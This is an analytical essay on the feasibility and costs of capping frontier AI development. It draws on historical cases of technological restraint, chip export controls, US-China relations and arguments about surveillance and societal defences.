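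### Nuclear power in America

People blame the decline of American nuclear power on protest, accidents, regulation or cost, depending on their politics. The order of events helps separate these causes.

Local protesters stopped a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in the early 1960s. Similar campaigns grew into national organisations, but AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) finds that they could never defeat nuclear power directly in national politics. Even the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 did not change that. The accident came too late to explain the collapse in reactor orders. Utilities placed their last orders in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and building costs had soared.

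Regulation explains much of the cost of nuclear reactors. Those begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts attributes this to increasingly strict safety rules, and above all to changes regulators made while plants were under construction. It is unsure whether activists pushed for such rules to make plants unaffordable or regulators had no reason to care if anyone built one.

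Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, describes the incentive that would produce the second result. The public blames officials when something they approved goes wrong, but gives them little credit when it goes well and rarely notices what they refuse. Protest probably strengthened this incentive, but nobody has measured by how much.

By 2023, only two reactors begun since 1978 had been completed or were starting up, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The older plants kept running and still produce about a fifth of US electricity. The halt may not be permanent. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island so that its owner, which had closed it as unprofitable, could reopen it.

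### Germany closes working reactors

Germany's anti-nuclear movement grew out of a 1970s fight over a plant at Wyhl, in the south-west, and its members helped found the Green Party. Rising costs were enough to stop companies from starting new reactors after 1982, but closing existing ones required political action. A government that included the Greens decided on a slow phase-out around 2000, and Angela Merkel's government later reversed that decision.

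In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima plant. Huge protests followed in Germany, and within weeks the Greens had won control of the state government in Baden-Württemberg, long a conservative stronghold. Chancellor Angela Merkel changed course and set a deadline of 2022 for closing every reactor. The last one shut in April 2023.

Cost cannot explain Germany's decision to close its reactors, since reactors are cheap to run once built. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of them added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused about 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution. The benefits, from less waste and a lower risk of accidents, came to $0.2 billion. Fukushima alone cannot explain the decision either, since France kept its reactors and Japan has restarted some. The accident had such an effect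 in Germany because a party and a mass movement already existed that could use it.

Harrison guesses in *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023) that protest raised the chance of the German phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points. He spent only a few hours on each case and has taken part in AI protests himself, so the figure is little more than one informed person's opinion.

Italians rejected nuclear power in a referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government tried to build new ones, but 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan in 2011. Although voters in Italy and Germany have kept out nuclear plants, both countries still use nuclear power by importing electricity from France, which gets about 70 per cent of its power from reactors.

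### Modified crops in Europe and the Americas

European opposition to genetically modified crops started late. Harrison's *Go Mobilize* describes 1973 to 1996 as a period when neither the public nor politicians cared much about genetic engineering. Then the first large shipments of modified American soya arrived, in the same year that British ministers admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people. After years of official reassurance about beef, shoppers were unwilling to listen to similar reassurance about soya.

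Supermarkets began removing genetically modified ingredients from their own products, and the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops from the late 1990s until 2004. Harrison estimates that protest raised the chance of this moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points, a larger effect than for German nuclear power. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU at the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had delayed approvals without justification. Approvals for import resumed, but since 2015 EU countries have been able to ban cultivation on their own territory, and more than half have done so.

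In 2019, European farmers grew genetically modified crops on about 0.1 million hectares, nearly all of it in Spain, compared with about 71 million hectares in the United States. European livestock farmers still feed their animals imported soya, most of it modified. The campaign against these crops has kept them out of most European fields for more than 25 years, but it did very little to stop companies developing them or farmers elsewhere planting them.

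A Brazilian court blocked genetically modified soya in 1998, but farmers in the south smuggled seed from Argentina and saved part of each harvest to sow the next year. The government gave in, allowing the crop under temporary permits in 2003 and a permanent law in 2005, and Brazil is now the world's second-largest grower of genetically modified crops. Open-weight models are as hard to recall as the seed was, because anyone who has a copy can make more.

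European shoppers also gave up very little by rejecting genetically modified maize. It is cheaper for farmers to grow, but it tastes the same as other maize and costs shoppers about the same. By contrast, people who use a chatbot every day would notice if they lost it.

### The boom and the airliner

For six months in 1964, American military jets flew faster than sound over Oklahoma City about eight times a day so officials could learn whether residents would get used to the noise. About a quarter of those interviewed said they could not live with it. Three years later, the Harvard physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom to fight the supersonic airliner that Boeing was designing with government money.

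Congress ended funding for the American supersonic airliner in March 1971. The Senate vote was close, 51 to 46, so the public campaign against the aircraft may well have decided it. But many opponents were more concerned about the cost than the sonic booms, and asked why taxpayers should finance an aircraft that airlines might never fly at a profit. A project that private investors were eager to fund would have been harder to stop.

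Two years later, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land. Britain and France had gone ahead with their own airliner, Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. The American ban closed most of its potential market, since it could fly at full speed across the Atlantic but not from New York to Los Angeles. Only the British and French national airlines bought it. Fuel costs and high fares hurt it too, but a rule in one very large market clearly limited what was worth building anywhere else. Europe's rules on crops had no such effect, because the Americas were a big enough market on their own.

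The US ban on civilian supersonic flight over land lasted half a century, until engineers could prevent sonic booms from disturbing people below. In January 2025, a test aircraft built by the start-up Boom Supersonic broke the sound barrier without an audible boom reaching the ground. That June, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban and set noise limits instead.

### Cloned and edited children

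Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Almost everyone was immediately revolted by the idea of cloning a person, and many countries soon made it a crime. Congress never banned it, but several states did. Companies now clone pets and polo horses, but nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human baby.

The taboo on human cloning was easier to maintain because cloning is dangerous. Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts, and many cloned animals die before birth or soon after, so anyone trying it on people would expect miscarriages and sick children. Demand is also low. Infertile couples can use IVF, and a government that cloned its best soldiers would have to wait 18 years for the clones to grow up.

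Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that any resulting child carries the change and can pass it on. It became much easier after 2012 with CRISPR, a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. About 75 countries forbid using it to start a pregnancy. Grace finds this restraint remarkable because countries mostly arrived at it separately, even though better genes might make them more competitive. That incentive is weak for now, since most traits a government might want depend on thousands of genes, and current tools can safely change very few.

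He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, broke the taboo in 2018. He edited embryos to disable a gene called CCR5, which HIV uses to enter cells, and twin girls were born that autumn. Doctors already had safer ways of protecting children whose fathers have HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans, but none alerted the public, and a journalist reported the experiment only after the births. A third edited child was born in 2019.

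Chinese guidelines prohibited He Jiankui's work, but no criminal law specifically covered it. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China then added embryo editing to its criminal code. No other births from edited embryos have come to light since. But in 2025 American start-ups began raising money for research on editing embryos, so the taboo may be weaker among investors than among doctors.

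### The Luddites

Angry people without political power have had much less success. In 1811, textile workers in Nottinghamshire began smashing knitting frames, and the movement soon spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire. They signed their threats as Ned Ludd, a mythical leader. Most objected to employers using machinery to cut wages and replace trained workers with untrained ones, not to the machinery itself.

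Wool finishers in Yorkshire had first asked Parliament to enforce an old statute against one of the machines, but Parliament repealed it in 1809. Once the attacks began, the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties and made frame-breaking punishable by death. Seventeen men were hanged at York in January 1813. Some employers raised wages for a while, but the movement was over by 1817 and the machines spread.

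Few Luddites could vote, and they had no way to turn a successful raid into a lasting rule. The protesters at Wyhl could found a party and win seats. Today's opponents of AI are more like the Wyhl protesters in this respect, and Harrison adds that campaigners such as PauseAI mostly fear a future catastrophe rather than losing their own jobs.

### How tempting were these technologies?

Grace's list would prove little if nobody had much to gain from the technologies on it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* therefore looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of the harm to others. It has investigated only three: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, also from AI Impacts, lists modified crops and the genetic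 engineering of humans as plausible cases that AI Impacts has not studied.

AI Impacts estimates that spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might cool the planet for $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring benefits a thousand times as large. Yet campaigners have blocked even small experiments. In 2021, Harvard researchers planned to test a balloon in Sweden without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region, and Swedish environmental groups objected, and the flight never took place. Trials that infected volunteers with COVID-19 might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but nobody ran one until several vaccines had been approved.

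Korzekwa, who wrote up the lessons of the three studies, also gives the best reason to doubt them. Society as a whole would have gained, but it is unclear that any one company or government could have kept much of the gain. A country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with everyone else, and Pfizer would have sold roughly as many doses a month or two later. The gain that any one of them gave up may therefore have been nearer $10 billion than $1 trillion.

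AI companies can charge for what they build, so this objection weakens the comparison considerably. Jeffrey Heninger did the three case studies, and a reader of his essay *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* replied that AI also pays off faster than nuclear power. A company can train and release a model within a year and perhaps break even a few years later. Geoengineering may soon provide a test, because a start-up called Stardust raised $60 million in 2025 to develop it. If governments become paying customers, the taboo on geoengineering research will come under commercial pressure for the first time.

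Some technologies that states gave up had obvious military value. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which they abandoned. Sweden could have built a bomb by the late 1950s but formally gave up its programme in 1968. Public opinion had turned against the bomb, but the government also thought a small arsenal would deter nobody and might draw the country into a war. Harrison estimates the influence of protest in Sweden at only 1 to 15 percentage points.

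Maas concedes that it is often hard to tell why a technology was abandoned, and that many of the projects looked too expensive or unlikely to work. A few of his examples are doubtful. He suggests, for instance, that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century because buyers saw petrol engines as more masculine, but batteries were also a far worse power source. However, historians are more likely to record the weapons that states built than the ones they quietly dropped, so restraint may be more common than it appears.

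He also names features that helped earlier efforts at restraint and that AI seemed to lack in 2022, including a long wait before any profit, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. Recent American polls now show public aversion to AI, but AI began producing profits long ago, and several rival companies are in charge of it.

### Lasting restraint, delay and relocation

| Technology | What stopped | For how long | What happened next |
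|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Some experiments worldwide, then riskier work in Cambridge | About seven months each time | Research resumed under rules that officials later relaxed |
| Nuclear power, United States | Nearly all new construction | From 1978 to 2013 | Old plants kept running |
| Nuclear power, Germany | Every plant | Since 2023 | Some imports of nuclear electricity |
| Modified crops, Europe | Most cultivation | Since the late 1990s | The Americas grow them and Europe imports them |
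| Supersonic airliners, United States | Boeing's project and flights over land | From the early 1970s | Concorde flew the Atlantic; Trump ordered the ban's repeal in 2025 |
| Human cloning | Any known birth | Since 1997 | No credible violation |
| Heritable gene editing | Nearly all births | Since CRISPR appeared in 2012 | Three known births in China |
| Textile machines | Some workshops, briefly | Months | The army suppressed the movement |

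Restraint lasted longest where officials could block a new project by withholding permission. The rules on nuclear power in the United States stayed in force until somebody changed them, so opponents did not have to win a vote every year. The halt in Cambridge, by contrast, had an end date and a review that could find the research acceptable.

Even a lasting rule tends to move an activity elsewhere if other countries want the product and can sell it back. Heninger thinks people exaggerate this danger because innovation depends on a few cities with the right people, investors and laws, and doesn't simply reappear abroad when a government suppresses it. China's newest reactor designs, for example, descend from American and German ones of the 1960s. He finds that such pauses have lasted about 50 years worldwide, without a police state to enforce them. But he also says preventing an invention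 is much easier than stopping others from copying one that exists. AI researchers can move or work remotely more easily than nuclear engineers, and a trained model can be sent abroad in minutes.

How much people lose by going without a technology also matters. Americans burned coal and gas instead of using more nuclear power, and passengers took slower planes instead of supersonic ones. A limit on frontier AI would be easier to maintain if customers could keep using existing models, as they could under MIRI's proposed treaty.

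A frontier AI company, like a nuclear utility, depends on lenders who would not finance something illegal. A small group is more like He Jiankui's laboratory, which needed only a few colleagues and ordinary equipment. Korzekwa points out that most earlier risks grew with the number of reactors or experiments, so restraint was worthwhile even if it sometimes failed. The birth of three gene-edited children did not make gene editing a danger to the world, but if a single AI model could cause a catastrophe, one small team would be enough.

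## Would governments keep the limits, and at what cost?

A cap on AI deters developers only while they expect to lose more by breaking it than they could gain. It also has to survive changes of government, and MIRI's version might have to last for decades.

### When does cheating pay?

In the economist Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime, a penalty deters a calculating offender if p × F > G, where p is the chance of detection, F is the penalty and G is the gain from the offence.

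Suppose a company expects to earn $10 billion from a model that exceeds the cap, and thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of being caught. To deter the company, the penalty must be more than $20 billion. If the authorities would seize the model before it earned anything, a penalty just above $10 billion would be enough, because the company would also lose the gain if caught. The condition is then p × F > (1 − p) × G, where p is the chance of being caught, F is the penalty and G is the gain.

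| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the company keeps its gain | Penalty needed if the authorities seize the model in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $100 billion | $90 billion |
| 50 per cent | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 90 per cent | $11 billion | $1.1 billion |

Today's fines, which punish breaches of safety duties rather than illegal training, are much smaller. New York's highest fine is $3 million. A company with a turnover of $50 billion would owe the European Union at most $1.5 billion. A fine of that size would deter the company in the example only if the authorities had an almost 90 per cent chance of catching it and seized the model in time.

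The threat of a large fine might well deter a company with 100,000 chips in one place. A small group is harder to catch and can't pay a large fine, so the law would have to threaten its members with prison. Even prison may not deter people who want to cause harm, or who believe their AI will save the world.

A state that cheats risks sanctions or sabotage rather than prison, and its reason to cheat depends on what it expects its rival to do. Let q be the chance that the rival is secretly cheating, and L the loss from letting the rival win. If cheating would avert that loss, the treaty deters the state only when p × F > G + q × L.

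Suppose a state would gain 30 arbitrary units by cheating, and has a 50 per cent chance of being caught and penalised 100. The expected penalty of 50 deters a state that trusts its rival. But if losing the race would set it back 200, the state will cheat once it thinks its rival is more than 10 per cent likely to be cheating. Doubling the penalty raises that threshold only to 35 per cent. Inspections that reassure a state about its rival may therefore prevent more cheating than harsher penalties.

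If leaders believe that any superintelligence, including their own, would kill everyone, they have no reason to win the race. MIRI's treaty depends on this belief spreading, and Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They also admit that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

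### Six changes of American policy in two years

Governments can also abandon a limit openly. The recent history of American chip controls is not encouraging about how long they would keep one.

| Date | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which would cap sales of advanced chips to most countries | Tighter |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration halts sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to meet earlier limits | Tighter |
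| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | It lets H20 sales resume | Looser |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | It allows sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese buyers | Looser |
| November 2026 | It restricts remote access and sales to five more countries, and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule | Tighter |

*Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes the H20 decisions, which came only three months apart. The Diffusion Rule formally remained in effect for a year and a half after officials said they would ignore it. The November rule then revived part of it by again requiring licences for exports to countries that are not American adversaries.

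Some of these decisions depended heavily on a few people. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* attributes the H200 approval partly to the personal relationship between Trump and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Huang lost that job over a scandal in November 2026, and within about a week the government tightened its rules and Nvidia stopped the shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this odd wording as a sign of disagreement within the government.

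A limit can also weaken without any change in the rules. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* summarises a New York Times investigation of the companies the Commerce Department had cleared to buy H200s. One of them, New Matrix, gave an address near Beijing where reporters found an empty building. Corporate records linked its owners to an investment firm the United States had put on a national security list. A cap with exceptions for approved projects would depend on officials refusing applications like this one.

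A cap on training would probably face stronger commercial pressure than the chip controls did. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia replied that it would lose nothing overall because other customers were waiting for the chips. The cap would reduce demand from those customers too.

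However, presidents made all six changes without a vote in Congress, and a statute would be harder to reverse. The controls were meant to secure commercial and military advantage, which a president can trade for something else. Leaders might take a limit more seriously if they thought it protected them from extinction, and the nuclear and ozone treaties have survived many changes of government. But a long halt needs a very low risk of repeal. If each new presidential term had a 10 per cent chance of ending it, the halt would have only a 59 per cent chance of lasting through five terms, or 20 years.

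### Could a coalition contain the countries that refuse?

A treaty between the United States and China would leave out many countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the treaty, argues that a coalition can close this gap even if some countries don't join, provided it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud access. Countries outside the coalition would get no new AI chips or chipmaking machines. Their existing chips would wear out and become obsolete, and inspectors would stop them from renting chips in coalition countries. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and poorer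 members would get technical help.

Researchers could still take their knowledge abroad. The treaty would therefore forbid citizens of member countries to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere, and those who did would risk arrest. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to work on safer projects, which would make them more expensive for a holdout to hire.

If a country still moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would begin with sanctions, go on to cyberattacks and finally seize or destroy the hardware. The team cites North Korea and Iran as precedents. North Korea is an awkward example, because sanctions made its nuclear weapons expensive but did not prevent it from building them. One country with a superintelligence would defeat the treaty's purpose.

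The plan is more convincing for a country without a chip industry. Such a country would need to smuggle in thousands of chips to approach the frontier, and the team thinks making up for a lack of hardware through research would take many years. The plan is much less convincing for its founders, since no coalition could easily coerce the United States or China.

The treaty asks a departing member to help disable its large clusters over 12 months, but a superpower could refuse. With a million H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed, it could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about a month. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Dismantling the chips and factories would extend the warning time to perhaps a decade, but they chose to keep the chips so people could continue using existing models.

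### What if China stays out?

Huawei seems to be catching up with Nvidia in China by number of chips sold. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips there in the first half of 2026 and Huawei shipped 572,000, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in Baptista and Pan's *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. But these figures don't account for how powerful each chip is, and they leave out Nvidia's much larger sales outside China.

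Huawei looks far weaker when analysts measure its output in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei's output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, using assumptions generous to Huawei. Its publisher, the Council on Foreign Relations, is a think tank that wants the export controls to continue.

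China is still trying to replace American chips. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that Huawei plans clusters of up to 100,000 chips to make up for the weakness of each one, and that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 of the chips in Inner Mongolia. The Chinese government has also held back imports. About 600,000 Nvidia H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Because China is already restricting these imports, a threat to withhold chips puts less pressure on its government.

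Huawei's chip output is small next to Nvidia's, but it still provides a lot of computing power. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. If each B300 equals 2.3 H100s, the ratio for the slightly older B200, that is about 140,000 to 370,000 H100-equivalents.

Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, even the lower number of chips could exceed MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about five hours and Aguirre's cap of 10^27 in seven months. Chip controls can therefore keep China well behind the United States, but they can't hold it below any of the proposed caps, so MIRI's coalition needs China as a member.

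### Talking to Beijing and threatening it

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risk. In September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent said in the same interview that American companies had to keep their lead.

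This resembles the early stage of MIRI's plan, which starts with confidence-building and transparency long before any halt. But neither agreement limits training, and the leaders disagree about regulation. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump rejected what he considers globalist regulation.

The chip controls also make cooperation harder. Days before the November summit, the United States tightened them, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. These could include new restrictions on rare earths, which American manufacturers need. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the two countries' trade truce ends in January. China has reason to suspect that an American proposal to limit chips for safety is another attempt to stay ahead. A proposal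 that also restricted American companies would be more credible.

Enforcing the limits could be more dangerous than a trade dispute. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff in which rival states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any attempt to dominate through AI. But the target may have nuclear weapons, and may see an attack on its data centres as the start of a war.

The attacker could also hit the wrong building, since a site with 1,000 chips can look like a supermarket from outside. A mistaken missile strike could kill people and provoke retaliation, so it would be harder to put right than a mistaken police search. MIRI's team says attacks should be limited to extreme cases and should minimise harm to bystanders, but it doesn't explain how a government would persuade a rival that an attack was meant only to enforce a treaty.

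### Limiting only private developers

Governments might restrict companies and exempt themselves. The EU's AI Act already excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. A cap with a similar exemption would leave companies with surplus chips and researchers, and defence ministries would be obvious candidates to buy the chips and hire the researchers.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest precedent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government ownership of the material for bombs, and no American company has built a bomb for itself. The government had built up more than 31,000 warheads by 1967.

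A state project would not have to release products to earn money, and it might protect its models better from theft. But officials could hide its accidents. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face and published its findings, and a classified project would be less likely to allow an investigation like that. A secret military project would also give rival states a reason to start their own, so the race might continue with more money and less public scrutiny.

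The project's leaders would have great power if it succeeded. Scher and colleagues fear that between one and ten people could control a superintelligence built by a private company, perhaps in partnership with the government. Moving the work to a ministry might not put more people in control. A president with an obedient superintelligence might no longer need the soldiers, officials and taxpayers whose cooperation limits what governments can do today.

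A government could instead license a few companies. This would make inspections easier, but the regulator might come to serve the companies it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture. The regulator would need people who understand frontier AI, and most such people work for those companies or hope to. The companies could argue for thresholds that suited their own models and for paperwork that rivals could not afford. Compliance costs of $10 million a year would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but could bankrupt a start-up. If hospitals and the army relied on three licensed companies, the regulator would also find it hard to shut one down.

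Gomes also worries about dependence between countries. He cites research that found GPUs for rent in public data centres in only 30 countries. Elsewhere, open-weight models are one of the few ways to use AI without sending data to a foreign company. He predicts that if governments restrict these models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to smuggled chips, unapproved services and providers in other jurisdictions. A 2025 survey offers some support for this prediction, as 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

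### What people would give up

The halt MIRI proposes would let people keep existing models, so the main loss would be whatever better ones might have done. Nobody knows how large that loss would be. Suppose, for illustration, that better AI would save 100,000 lives a year through new medicines, and a halt delayed it by ten years. A million lives would be lost to the delay. Counting only people alive today, the halt would need to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.012 percentage points to save more lives than that.

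That reduction is tiny compared with the risks many researchers report. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. But these are opinions, and 62 per cent of respondents gave a lower figure. The calculation also assumes the halt works. If the halt pushed development into secret military projects, people would lose the medicines and might be in more danger than before.

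Scher and colleagues list other drawbacks of their treaty. It would end the American lead in AI, hurt financial markets and let foreign inspectors see sensitive information.

They defend the limits on AI research by pointing out that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research. Their ban on assisting forbidden work would go further, because it would cover teaching and publishing in a field that many thousands of people study. Censorship of this kind has also failed before. In 1979 the US government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar information.

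Surveillance could also spread to personal computers. Scher and colleagues want to avoid this by restricting research. They doubt that anyone could monitor all those machines, and write that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable." But if the research ban failed, a government that had accepted their reasoning would struggle to justify leaving those computers alone.

### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most general argument for accepting such intrusions in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows how to uninvent a technology.

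Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Suppose a million people have the means to cause a disaster and each has a one in a million chance of wanting to. The chance that at least one of them wants to is 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. If a hundred million people have the means, disaster is almost certain, so deterring most people would not be enough.

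Black balls can also cause harm through states or by accident. A weapon might give an advantage to whichever country strikes first, or an experiment might be dangerous in a way nobody foresaw. AI could fit any of these descriptions, depending on whether the threat is a criminal with an open-weight model, a race between governments, or a company that loses control of its own system.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which preventive policing and global governance are weak and people have many different motives. As an extreme example of stronger policing, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones so that officials could stop a crime as it began. He doesn't recommend this now, and he warns that it could lead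 to tyranny.

That danger is central to the case against him. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government would make lasting totalitarianism more likely, because no free countries would be left to compete with it or show its subjects a better life. Global surveillance powerful enough to stop every black ball could also stop every opposition movement. Permanent tyranny would be a catastrophe too, so a fair comparison has to include its probability.

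The urn is also a misleading picture of invention, because one discovery can protect people from another. Vaccines made smallpox less dangerous, and encryption protects messages that computers made easier to steal. The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that a civilisation survives by creating knowledge quickly enough to solve its problems, and that slowing down leaves it exposed to dangers it hasn't anticipated.

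Critics can add that humanity has survived many new technologies, though this is weak evidence because nobody would be here to consider the question if one had killed everyone. Bostrom's argument also doesn't show that AI is a black ball. That requires separate evidence of how dangerous AI is and how cheaply people can build it.

### Building defences instead

If preventing every dangerous project is too difficult or too oppressive, society could make itself harder to harm. Jamie Bernardi and colleagues proposed in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that governments prepare to avoid, withstand and repair the damage from harmful uses, since restricting AI becomes less feasible as more people can develop it. Developers could use the best models to find and fix security flaws before criminals have similar models. Companies that make DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences, and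 cleaner indoor air would slow the spread of a pathogen whether it came from a laboratory or from nature.

These measures work whatever hardware the attacker owns, so they are particularly valuable against small groups that have a few chips or a published model and are hard to stop with any cap. They would also spare ordinary computer owners from inspection.

Scher and colleagues consider defences worthwhile but insufficient. They suggest that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may always be cheaper than the defence against them. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may have an advantage at first. For instance, AI might one day help secure all important software, but hospitals and power companies would need time to install the fixes. A superintelligence might also invent weapons or methods of manipulation that nobody has anticipated.

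Their reply is persuasive about superintelligence, because an opponent that can outthink its defenders could look for whatever the defenders had missed. But they go too far in calling it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology will be catastrophic and too hard to defend against, since much of that claim rests on inventions that don't exist. The reply is also less persuasive about the misuse of today's models. A delay of even a year or two would help hospitals install those fixes, so a cap that later fails could still be useful if people spent the time on defence.

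Defences also don't depend on a treaty. A country can secure its software and clean its air without China's consent, and those improvements would remain if a later president abandoned the cap.
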